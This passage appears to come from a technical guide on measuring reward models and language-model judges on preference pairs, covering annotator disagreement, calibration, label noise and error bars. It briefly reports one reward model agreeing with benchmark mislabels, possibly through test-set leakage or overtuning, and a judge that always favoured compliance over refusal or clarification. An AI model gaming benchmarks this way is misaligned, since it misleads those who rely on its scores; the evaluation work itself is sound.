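A tester has to estimate p, and putting the observed vote shares into the formula gives a ceiling that is too high on average. With five votes on a coin-flip pair, the larger side gets 68.75% of the votes on average, although the true ceiling is 50%. With three votes the average is 75%, and with one vote it is always 100%. Ishida and colleagues prove that this estimate is generally biased and that the bias shrinks as the number of votes per item grows. They also give an unbiased version, but it requires knowing which side is truly ahead on each item. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses the same problem for emotion labels.

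A second estimate tends to be too low instead of too high. The tester holds out one annotator at a time and checks how often that person agrees with the majority of the others, counting ties as half. On average, this agreement can't exceed the true ceiling, because the majority of the others sometimes picks the less popular response. For pairs with p at 0.6 and five votes each, the first method gives about 70% and the second about 53%. Reporting both gives a range that should contain the true value of 60%, and more votes narrow the range.

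Any such estimate applies only to the kind of people who voted. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one language-model judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. Across the qualities rated, the judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the average of three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the average of five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings as badly as the judge's scores did.

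A ceiling based on the crowdworkers' agreement with one another would have been high, and the judge would have seemed to fail badly. Narayanan's study doesn't establish why the panels differed. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores before the second, so the procedure may explain part of the difference.

### Scores near 50% and scores above the ceiling

A model that always picks the minority's choice scores 100% minus the ceiling, so if the ceiling is 58%, expected scores range from 42% to 58%. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about plus or minus seven points, so a score of 50% is consistent with a model that guesses, one that matches popular taste well, or one that picks the minority's choice slightly more often than not. A low score is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but a score clearly below 50% is more informative because it means the model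 tends to pick the minority's choice, perhaps by rewarding long answers where most people want short ones.

A score well above the ceiling also needs an explanation. Suppose a model gets 75% on 400 pairs with an estimated ceiling of 58%, which is far too large a gap for luck. There are three likely causes:

- **Leakage.** The test pairs were in the training data, and the model memorized how individual votes fell. Ishida and colleagues note that beating the lowest possible error may be a sign of overfitting to the test set.
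- **A shared bias.** One annotator or one language model labelled all the pairs, and the tested model learned the same tastes. Someone who always picks the joke gives predictable labels even if the public is evenly split.
- **A wrong ceiling.** Careless votes pull the shares towards 50%, which lowers the estimate. The hold-one-out method also tends to give too low a figure.

Votes from new annotators help to distinguish these explanations. If the score stays at 75% against the new votes, the ceiling was wrong. If it falls, the tester can ask the original labeller to judge some new pairs. A model whose preferences match the labeller's will also score well on those pairs, but one that memorized the test labels will not.

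### Why annotators split

*Diverging Preferences* examines why votes were divided in MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). Zhang and colleagues read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and identified ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the categories consistently, and their agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa just under 0.6). A pair can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

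| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
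| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

An underspecified prompt allows more than one sensible reading. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response introduced itself as a database server and the other displayed a command prompt, and each would suit some users. Differences in taste are even more common, and better instructions to annotators would not remove them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from differing preferences, but standard training treats a dissenting vote as noise.

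The last row is an exception because an expert check may move some of those pairs to the hard subset. These pairs make up as much as a quarter of the divided HelpSteer2 sample, so a tester who puts every split vote in the ambiguous subset will excuse some real mistakes.

People can also disagree because they have to choose between two responses that are about equally good. The table doesn't show this cause because Zhang and colleagues left out pairs on which every vote was a tie or a slight preference.

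### Conflict and indifference

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that a single person can be undecided in two different ways, and that a forced choice hides both. In their model, a person has several priorities with weights w, and each priority contributes evidence e, which is positive if it favours A and negative if it favours B. Two sums describe the comparison:

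strength = Σ w · |e|

balance = Σ w · e

The person is indifferent if the strength is below a threshold, because the two answers differ little on anything they care about. They are conflicted if the strength is high but the balance is small relative to it. Suppose two priorities each have a weight of 0.5. Evidence of 0.05 and −0.05 gives a strength of 0.05, while evidence of 0.8 and −0.8 gives a strength of 0.8. The balance is 0 in both cases, so Bradley-Terry gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, although the person would accept either answer in the first case and may be unhappy with both in the second.

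Some evidence suggests that such indecision is common. Flanigan and Si went through interviews from an earlier study in which 20 people each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen of them showed at least one sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that the choice was difficult.

They then simulated people with five priorities and tried to learn the weights from their answers. With moderate thresholds for indecision, the total error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 when people could report indecision. It was 0.16 when people always chose a side and followed Bradley-Terry exactly, and 0.34 when the learner discarded undecided answers. Separating conflict from indifference barely improved accuracy. The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, whereas real annotators might choose "no preference" to avoid effort. The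 results still support offering that option and keeping those answers, even if a tester records them only as undecided.

### How confident models are on divided pairs

On an ambiguous pair, a model can't predict the preferred response better than chance, but it can give the two responses similar scores. Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to test whether reward models do this. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with strong opposing preferences gets a smaller margin between its scores than a randomly chosen pair without them. A model whose margins are unrelated to disagreement gets 0.5.

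Every standard reward model scored below that. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model got 0.494 on MultiPref, and a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model got 0.400, which means the Nemotron model's margins tended to be larger on the divided pairs. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority label did not fix this.

Agreed ties were easier for the models. One reward model trained on HelpSteer2 ratings gave an average score difference of 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they held strong opposing preferences and 0.86 when most called a tie. A language-model judge that could declare a tie showed a similar pattern. The table gives the share of pairs on which it named a winner:

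| Annotators' votes | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agree on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Divided, with strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

These decisions can put some chatbots at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues used a separate model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by a language-model judge. In 21 of them, people could reasonably disagree about whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred the complying response every time. On six prompts with an unclear request, one of the chatbots asked for clarification, and the judge preferred the other response in five cases.

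The researchers recommend that general benchmarks keep only pairs with high agreement. That makes sense for measuring ranking accuracy, but it would remove the pairs that show whether a model is overconfident. A large margin on a divided pair isn't always a defect, because a developer may want a reward model to enforce a fixed policy, such as refusing whenever some users would see a danger. In that case, the vote share is the wrong target.

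### Calibration against vote shares

If the aim is to predict what people prefer, calibration is a better measure than accuracy on ambiguous pairs. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as calibrated on pairs if its predicted probabilities match how often responses win. For example, among all the comparisons in which the model gives the first response a 70% chance of winning, that response should win 70% of the time. A reward model's probability is calculated by putting the margin between its two scores into the Bradley-Terry formula.

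The usual summary is the expected calibration error. The tester groups pairs by predicted probability, takes the difference between the average prediction and the actual share of wins in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. The two responses in each pair must be in random order, because if the tester always uses the probability of the chosen response, that response wins every time by definition.

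Two other measures score each pair separately. If q is the model's probability for A and v is the share of votes for A, they are

log loss = −v · log(q) − (1 − v) · log(1 − q)

Brier score = v · (1 − q)² + (1 − v) · q²

Both are lowest when q equals v. They also work with one vote per pair, because a model still gets the best average score by giving the true share. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) relies on this property to train language-model judges to state probabilities.

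Suppose a test has 200 ambiguous pairs. On half of them, 55% of annotators prefer one response, and on the other half, 65% do. Models 1, 2 and 3 all rank the more popular response first on every pair, so each reaches the accuracy ceiling of 60%, but Model 3 gives the same probability on every pair.

| Model | Probability on 55% pairs | Probability on 65% pairs | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss | Brier score |
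|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 65% | 60% | 0 | 0.668 | 0.238 |
| 2 | 95% | 95% | 60% | 0.35 | 1.229 | 0.363 |
| 3 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.673 | 0.240 |

Model 2 is badly overconfident, although its accuracy on these pairs is perfect. A model that always predicted 50% would have a log loss of 0.693 and a Brier score of 0.25, so Model 2's probabilities are worse than no information. Calibration error isn't enough by itself, because Model 3 has a calibration error of zero only because its mistakes on the two halves cancel out. Only the log loss and Brier score put it behind Model 1, and the difference in those scores is small because the vote shares are so similar.

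A common way to correct overconfidence is to divide all of a model's margins by a constant, which leaves its rankings unchanged. Model 2's probability of 95% corresponds to a margin of 2.94, and dividing that margin by 7.3 lowers the probability to 60%. But the same division would lower the probability for a distinct pair with a margin of 5 from 99% to 67%. A single constant works only if the model already gives ambiguous pairs smaller margins than distinct ones.

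The constant should also be fitted to vote shares, because fitting to majority labels pushes a model towards 100% confidence even on items where annotators disagree. In an example from *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of items, so the correct confidence is 70%, but every item in the group gets the same majority label. After three standard corrections were fitted to those labels, the remaining error was concentrated in that group.

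For pairs that most annotators call a tie, a tester can compute the AUROC as for divided pairs, using small margins as the sign of a tie. The tester then doesn't have to choose a tolerance and can compare models whose scores have different scales.

### Training models to express disagreement

Real reward models can resemble Models 1 and 2. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares two Bradley-Terry models built from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, one trained on vote shares and the other on majority labels for 40,000 pairs from the PersonalLLM dataset. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, their accuracies were nearly equal at 59.2% and 59.5%, but log loss was 0.729 for the vote-share model and 1.251 for the majority-label model. Majority labels did not always make calibration worse. After training on MultiPref, the majority-label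 model had the better Brier score on RewardBench, at 0.194 against 0.209.

Vote shares help because they teach the model to use smaller margins. But a small margin can mean either that two responses are equally good in everyone's eyes or that people value them very differently. Fang and colleagues try to separate these cases by giving each response an average reward r and a spread s:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

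Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average is higher by 1, 92% of people prefer A when both spreads are 0.5, and 64% do when both are 2.

Comparisons alone can't determine r and s, because doubling every r and s leaves every probability the same. Fang and colleagues therefore add two coarse labels for each response, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. If a response has an 84% chance of being above 0 and a 50% chance of being above 1, its average and spread must both be 1.

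With training data from HelpSteer3, one version of this model reached 61.4% accuracy on PPE-P, only slightly above the Bradley-Terry model's 60.9%. Its Brier score was better, at 0.246 compared with 0.267, but its log loss of 0.742 was still worse than predicting 50% for every pair. On RewardBench, its accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 79.4% for the Bradley-Terry model. The coarse labels came from a language-model judge, so some of the gain may come from the judge's knowledge of quality.

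Zhang and colleagues had earlier trained a similar model that gives each response an average and a spread. On MultiPref, it was about as accurate as ordinary Bradley-Terry training (66.4% against 66.3%) but raised the AUROC for divided pairs from 0.458 to 0.615. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses several reward models, adding each new one to correct the remaining difference between the models' combined predictions and the vote shares. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that training on the strength of preferences also makes a model less confident on subtle or ambiguous pairs.

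Accuracy and calibration often improve together. Thies and colleagues computed calibration errors for reward models on RewardBench 2 and found that well-calibrated models tended to rank high on the leaderboard. The link was strong but imperfect, and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following.

We can learn little about ambiguous pairs from that result, for two reasons. The items they used have a correct answer, so calibration there means that a model's confidence matches how often it is correct. They also tested whether the models gave the right probability to the best of four responses, and they prove that a model can pass this test and still give wrong probabilities for pairs.

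### Comparing judges with people on contested items

Low agreement among people can make a model look better than human. *Beyond correlation* proposed reporting a judge's performance separately for items with high and low human agreement. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines how that comparison can go wrong, using ratings of code summaries, commit messages (short notes that explain a change to a program) and code readability. These ratings are for single items, but the same problem arises with pairs.

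He and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the most contested half of the commit messages, GPT-4's ratings of how well a message explained the reason for a change agreed with the median human rating at 0.63. The human raters agreed with one another at only 0.40, but GPT-4 had an easier target, because a median is less noisy than an individual rating. When they compared each person with the median of the others, human agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's lead was no longer statistically significant.

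On the code summaries that people disagreed about most, GPT-4-turbo reached 0.41 to 0.45, while human agreement was near zero. The researchers replaced GPT-4-turbo with a human rater and used the other two raters to select the contested summaries. The human rater had a similar lead, so the selection alone could produce GPT-4-turbo's lead.

Suppose five annotators split three to two on a pair, and each is scored against the other four. Each of the three majority voters faces a two-two tie, which earns half credit, and each of the two minority voters faces a majority on the other side, which earns no credit. Average human agreement is therefore 1.5 out of 5, or 30%. A model that guesses at random gets 50% on average, so it appears to do better than people.

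The remedy is to use one group of votes to select the ambiguous pairs and another to score both the model and the people. When He and colleagues did this for the contested commit messages, GPT-4 and the human raters scored almost the same. On the same messages, the newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.50 and 0.56, compared with 0.57 for a person measured against the rest of the panel.

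## Measuring the hard-subset gap and finding its cause

The hard-subset gap is a model's ranking accuracy on distinct pairs minus its accuracy on hard pairs. A large gap may reflect a real weakness in the model, but chance, wrong labels and the choice of pairs can also produce one. The hypothetical evaluation below compares two reward models on 1,500 pairs, each from a different prompt.

| Subset | Pairs | Model A | Model B |
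|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct | 1,000 | 94% | 97% |
| Ambiguous | 300 | 58% | 61% |
| Hard | 200 | 68% | 56% |
| All | 1,500 | 83.3% | 84.3% |

B leads overall but trails A by 12 points on hard pairs, which make up only 13% of the test. Because B leads by 3 points on each of the other two subsets, A would lead overall if more than a fifth of the pairs were hard.

### The gap and its margin of error

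A's gap is 94 − 68 = 26 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating test items as a random sample from a larger population, which makes it possible to estimate how far chance could have moved a score. For an accuracy a on n pairs, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n). The distinct and hard subsets contain different pairs, so their squared errors add up:

standard error of the gap = √( a_D(1 − a_D)/n_D + a_H(1 − a_H)/n_H )

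For A, the standard error of the gap is √(0.94 · 0.06/1000 + 0.68 · 0.32/200), or 3.4 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 6.6 points, so the interval runs from about 19 to 33 points. B's gap is 41 points, plus or minus 7.

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 hard pairs. Adding a million distinct pairs would reduce A's margin only from 6.6 to 6.5 points. With about 370 hard pairs, the margin would fall to 5 points, and with about 1,220 it would fall to 3.

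The formula is unreliable when a small subset has an accuracy near 100%. If a model ranks all 50 distinct pairs correctly, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval gives a more sensible range of 93% to 100%. It is one of the methods that Chandrahas (2026) implements in *evalci*, a software library for comparing test results.

A language-model judge adds another source of random error, because it may give a different answer each time it is asked about the same pair. Averaging its scores over several repeats of each pair reduces this error. In an example by Miller, where the items' chances of being answered correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1, asking twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. The reduction can't exceed two-thirds, however many repeats are used, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of items.

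### Comparing two models on the same pairs

A and B ranked the same pairs, so a tester can compare their results pair by pair. The table shows one possible set of counts that fits their scores. "Right" means the model agreed with the label.

| Subset | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right | A minus B, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct | 925 | 15 | 45 | 15 | −3.0 (−4.5 to −1.5) |
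| Ambiguous | 134 | 40 | 49 | 77 | −3.0 (−9.2 to 3.2) |
| Hard | 92 | 44 | 20 | 44 | 12.0 (4.3 to 19.7) |
| All | 1,151 | 99 | 114 | 136 | −1.0 (−2.9 to 0.9) |

The difference in accuracy depends only on the pairs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If, out of n pairs, only A is right on b and only B is right on c, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. For the hard pairs, the difference is 24/200, or 12 points, with a standard error of 3.9 points. This is fairly strong evidence that A is better on hard pairs, although the true difference could be as small as 4 points. B's overall lead could easily be due to chance.

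Treating the two hard-subset scores as independent would give a wider interval, from 2.6 to 21.4 points. Comparing the models pair by pair narrows the interval because both tend to fail on the same pairs. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance, since it requires no new data.

McNemar's test uses the same counts. If the models were equally accurate, the 64 pairs on which only one was right should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 44 to 20 would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. When there are fewer than 25 such pairs, *evalci* calculates this probability exactly instead of approximating it.

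The result is less convincing if A and B are two of ten models, because ten models allow 45 comparisons and some will look significant by luck. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest probability by the number of comparisons, which would turn 0.4% into 18%. Chandrahas applied this correction to nine models' published scores on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions, and three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were no longer significant. Only total scores were public, so that analysis could not use pairing, which might have confirmed more of the gaps. Publishing each model's result on every preference pair makes pairing possible.

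### Pairs that share a prompt

The calculations so far assume that the pairs are independent. Suppose instead that the 200 hard pairs came from 50 prompts, each with one chosen response and four rejected ones. A model's rankings of pairs from the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together. If they were always all right or all wrong, the test would have 50 independent results, and the margin on A's gap would grow from 6.6 to 13 points. With a correlation of 0.5 within prompts, the margin would be about 10 points.

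The remedy is to resample by prompt:

1. Draw prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test, keeping all the pairs that belong to each one.
2. Compute the gap on this new sample.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

A tester should resample this way whenever pairs share a prompt, a response or a source text. Distinct and hard pairs from the same prompt must stay together in the resampling, because they violate the gap formula's assumption that the two subsets are independent. The same procedure applies to the difference between models A and B.

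Miller found that grouping questions by passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but increased it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. If a reported margin of 6.6 points were too small by that much, the correct margin would be between 11 and 17 points.

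### How many hard pairs a test needs

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple formula for planning a comparison. If people prefer one model's answers with probability 0.5 + δ, the number of votes needed for a 90% chance of detecting this is about

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

The formula is for votes between two chatbots, but it also works for pairs that only one of the two models, A or B, ranks correctly. A was right on 44 of those 64 pairs, or 69%, so δ is 0.19 and the formula gives 75 pairs. Only one model was right on about a third of the hard pairs, so 75 such pairs would require about 234 hard pairs. The invented test is therefore slightly too small to detect a 12-point difference reliably.

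Detecting a smaller difference takes far more data. If A's true lead were 4 points and the models still disagreed on 32% of pairs, A would be right on about 56% of those. The tester would then need about 670 such disagreements, which would take about 2,100 hard pairs. A test with 200 hard pairs that finds no significant difference between two models therefore doesn't show that they are equally good.

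Lee found that close contests are common on Chatbot Arena. Of 34 pairs of chatbots with at least 200 non-tied votes, six had a win rate between 40% and 60%. At the median margin of those six, a reliable result would take about 500 votes. Lee also found that preferences varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, whose prompts are fixed and more structured, than on Arena. A hard subset built around a few similar tasks may likewise need fewer pairs to reveal differences, but the result would then apply to a narrower range of requests.

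### Correcting for wrong labels

As with the reversed labels discussed earlier, if a share e of labels is wrong, a model with true accuracy a has an expected score of a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. Solving for a gives

true accuracy = (observed − e) / (1 − 2e)

This is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which was originally used to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the general version, which allows different error rates for true successes and true failures.

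Suppose experts find that 12% of the hard labels and 1% of the distinct labels are wrong.

| Model | Distinct, observed | Distinct, corrected | Hard, observed | Hard, corrected | Gap, observed | Gap, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.0% | 94.9% | 68.0% | 73.7% | 26.0 | 21.2 |
| B | 97.0% | 98.0% | 56.0% | 57.9% | 41.0 | 40.1 |

The correction reduces A's gap by about five points and B's by only one. B's gap changes less because its hard score is close to 50%, where reversing a label is almost as likely to raise the score as to lower it. The correction also increases A's lead over B on hard pairs from 12 to 15.8 points, because random label errors move every model's score towards 50%.

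By the same formula, label noise would explain A's whole gap between distinct and hard accuracy only if 30% of the hard labels were wrong. For B, the figure is 44%. An expert check of even 100 hard labels would usually be enough to tell a 12% error rate from a 30% one.

Dividing by 1 − 2e also magnifies the random error, so the correction widens the margin on A's gap from 6.6 to 8.6 points. If the 12% comes from an audit of only 100 hard pairs, the margin is about 9.5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the labels are poor; at e = 0.4, it would multiply the error by five. The correction makes no sense on ambiguous pairs, where the accuracy ceiling is the right comparison.

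### When wrong labels are not independent of the model's errors

The correction assumes that the model is as accurate on wrongly labelled pairs as on the other pairs in the subset. With 12% noise, 24 of the 200 hard pairs have the wrong label. A's observed score is 136 out of 200 in every row below, but its true accuracy depends on how many of those 24 it ranked correctly.

| A's rankings on the 24 mislabelled pairs | True hard accuracy | Gap |
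|---|---|---|
| All correct | 80% | 15 |
| As accurate as on the other hard pairs | 73.7% | 21 |
| Half correct, as if guessing | 68% | 27 |
| All wrong, like the labels | 56% | 39 |

The third row is likely when wrong labels concentrate on close pairs. Suppose A guesses on the 100 closest hard pairs and ranks 86 of the other 100 correctly. If all 24 wrong labels are among the closest 100 pairs, they don't change A's expected score, because a guess matches a wrong label as often as a right one. A's true accuracy is 68%, so correcting it to 73.7% would understate the real gap.

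There is good reason to expect this pattern. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators err more often when two responses are close in quality. In one of their calculations, a tenfold increase in the variance of response quality raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 84% with the same annotators. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a content moderation paper, also warns that the Rogan–Gladen correction becomes inaccurate when label errors are more common on harder items.

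One remedy is to estimate and correct for the noise separately in close and less close pairs. With a noise rate of 24% on the close pairs and zero on the others, the formula gives 50% and 86%, which average to the correct 68%. This still doesn't help if the model and the annotators make the same mistakes, as in the last row of the table.

Relabelling all 200 hard pairs avoids the assumption. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) computes this kind of "corrected accuracy" for other kinds of test by fixing the labels that people found to be wrong and removing the items with no clear answer. Preference pairs with no clear answer belong in the ambiguous subset.

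### Wrong labels in real benchmarks

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and four other benchmarks. They collected answers from 114 models and estimated each model's general ability θ. They then described the chance that a model agrees with an item's label as

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply agreement changes with ability, c is the agreement expected from very weak models, and d is the agreement expected from very strong ones. Land and Bikel fitted this curve to each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. On a hard but correctly labelled item, stronger models agree with the label more often, so d = 1 fits better. If stronger models agree less often, d = 0 fits better and the label is suspect.

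This method is useful for separating hard pairs from mislabelled ones, since weak models may fail on both. It flagged 874 of 19,164 items. After weighing the judgments of several strong models, GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Among the 200 most suspicious items, it judged 95% to be mislabelled. If the strong models all make the same mistake, GPT-5.4 could judge a correct label to be wrong.

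Many of the errors came from the rules used to build the benchmarks. In RM-Bench, for example, the "correct" response may be so brief that a detailed response with a small flaw is arguably better. These errors affect the hard comparisons most. Other errors came from older datasets that benchmark developers had copied without checking.

Land and Bikel also found one model whose errors were clearly not independent of the label errors. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for other reward models. On a subset with 12% wrong labels, that difference would add 4.8 points of undeserved accuracy. The model may have seen the test items in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, but the model's answers alone can't show which.

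### Noise in training data

Test labels often come from the same sources as training labels, so studies of training data give some idea of how noisy test labels are. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five public datasets with the reward model FsfairX. On UltraFeedback and three others, it gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. It disagreed with the labels less often on a dataset of computer code where the rejected response contains a deliberately inserted bug.

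FsfairX makes mistakes too, so the 20% to 30% disagreement doesn't directly measure label noise. If FsfairX picks the better response 85% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the label errors, then between 7% and 21% of the labels are wrong. That range is doubtful for UltraFeedback, which was part of FsfairX's training data, because the model may have learned some of the wrong labels, making the noise look lower than it is. Some of the disagreement may also come from UltraFeedback's tied pairs, described earlier, whose labels are arbitrary rather than wrong.

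Some of the disagreements probably reflect bad labels. When the researchers trained two language models on HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, keeping only the pairs where FsfairX agreed with the label raised the models' average benchmark scores by 0.7 and 0.4 points.

Human labels can also be unstable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare chatbot answers and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They missed the swap in 91% of these cases. Participants agreed with the existing labels in HH-RLHF only 56% of the time, though some of those pairs may be ambiguous.

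A popular finding seems to suggest that label noise hardly matters. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the training labels in four datasets, and their reward models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. The flipped labels mostly made the models less confident and reversed relatively few rankings.

There are three reasons not to apply this to the hard-subset gap. First, random guessing scores 50%, so a model whose best accuracy is 65% would keep 77% of that accuracy even if it learned nothing. Second, most of the models were too weak on RewardBench's Chat Hard category for Shen and colleagues to measure the effect of noise there. Third, the experiment concerns training labels, whereas wrong test labels lower the measured accuracy directly.

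Wu later repeated the experiment and varied which labels were wrong. Flipping 10% of labels at random reduced accuracy by only 0.9 points. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins left the model almost unable to separate good responses from bad ones, while flipping the 30% with the largest margins did much less damage. Flipping half of the labels at random also raised the correlation between the model's scores and response length from 0.16 to 0.39. Noisy training labels on close pairs are therefore one possible cause of a hard-subset gap. A gap with this cause is a real weakness in the model, and correcting every test label would not remove it.

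### Finding the cause of a gap

Five explanations can account for much the same gap, but each predicts a different result when the tester changes one thing.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Have experts relabel the hard pairs without seeing the old labels | The gap shrinks under the new labels |
| Selection of the pairs | Sort the same pool again with an unrelated panel of models | Accuracy on hard pairs changes a lot, although the labels are the same |
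| Different topics | Compare distinct and hard pairs within each topic | The gaps within topics are much smaller than the overall gap |
| Surface cues | Swap the styles of the correct and incorrect responses | Accuracy rises when style favours the correct response |
| Lack of knowledge | Add the relevant fact to the prompt and leave the responses alone | Accuracy rises with the style unchanged |

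Checking the labels first makes sense because wrong labels distort the results of the other checks. The comparison by topic comes next because it needs no new data. Suppose the invented test contains chat and mathematics, and A's results are as follows.

| Topic | Distinct pairs | A's accuracy | Hard pairs | A's accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 800 | 97% | 50 | 80% | 17 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 82% | 150 | 64% | 18 |
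| All | 1,000 | 94% | 200 | 68% | 26 |

The overall gap is larger than the gap in either topic because most distinct pairs are chat and most hard pairs are mathematics, where A is weaker. If the distinct pairs had the same mix of topics as the hard ones, A would score 85.75% on them and its gap would be about 18 points. Also correcting for the label noise, assuming it's equally common in both topics, reduces the gap to about 13 points, plus or minus 9. Together, these corrections remove about half of the original gap, and the rest is unlikely to be due to chance.

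Land and Bikel found that real reward models tended to do better on preference benchmarks, and worse on multiple-choice mathematics, than their overall ability would suggest. An accuracy gap between easy chat pairs and hard mathematics pairs could therefore appear even if difficulty had no effect.

The selection of pairs matters most when comparing models. If the panel that sorted the pairs included a model closely related to B, the hard subset would contain too many pairs that B tends to get wrong, as with the circular sorting described earlier. If the tester replaces that model, sorts the pool again and finds that A scores 67% and B 65%, then most of A's original 12-point lead came from the choice of pairs.

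The tests for surface cues and missing knowledge involve editing the pairs, and the tester should edit all 200 hard pairs, not just the 64 that A got wrong. Almost any edit changes a few rankings by accident, and in a set that contains only errors, every changed ranking counts as an improvement. If giving both responses the same plain style corrects 34 of A's errors but creates 10 new ones, the net gain is 24 pairs, or 12 points. Testing only the 64 errors would miss the 10 new ones and suggest a gain of 17 points.

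Model A may misrank a pair for several reasons at once. For example, it might choose a polished wrong answer because it lacks the fact needed to identify the right one and can only rank the answers by style. Either adding the fact or removing the polish might then correct the ranking. Making both changes together shows whether their effects overlap. If each change alone raises accuracy by 12 points and the two together raise it by 14, they mostly correct the same pairs.

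### Comparing gaps from different tests

The gap depends on where the tester drew the line between distinct and hard pairs. Suppose 120 of the 200 hard pairs fooled at least half of the panel, and A ranked 72 of them correctly. If the tester had called only those pairs hard, A's hard accuracy would be 60% and its gap would be 34 points instead of 26, even though the model and its rankings were the same.

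Real benchmarks differ in more than the threshold. RM-Bench creates hard pairs by giving the wrong response a more elaborate style. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, scores reports out of 100 based on language models' judgments and drops pairs whose scores differ by more than 10 points. The remaining pairs are close in measured quality, so some may be ambiguous rather than hard. A model that is sensitive to style but good at judging long reports could have a gap of 30 points on RM-Bench and 10 on DeepResearch RewardBench.

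The format of the test can also create a gap. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu et al.) notes that reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Most items in RewardBench 2 require the model to rank one response above three others. If the three comparisons were independent, a model that is right in 90% of single comparisons would succeed on only 73% of such items, a drop of 17 points even though the individual comparisons are no harder.

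Even within one test, a small gap isn't necessarily good. The next table adds three invented models to A and B.

| Model | Distinct | Hard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 68% | 26 |
| A after more training | 98% | 70% | 28 |
| B | 97% | 56% | 41 |
| C | 58% | 55% | 3 |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 0 |

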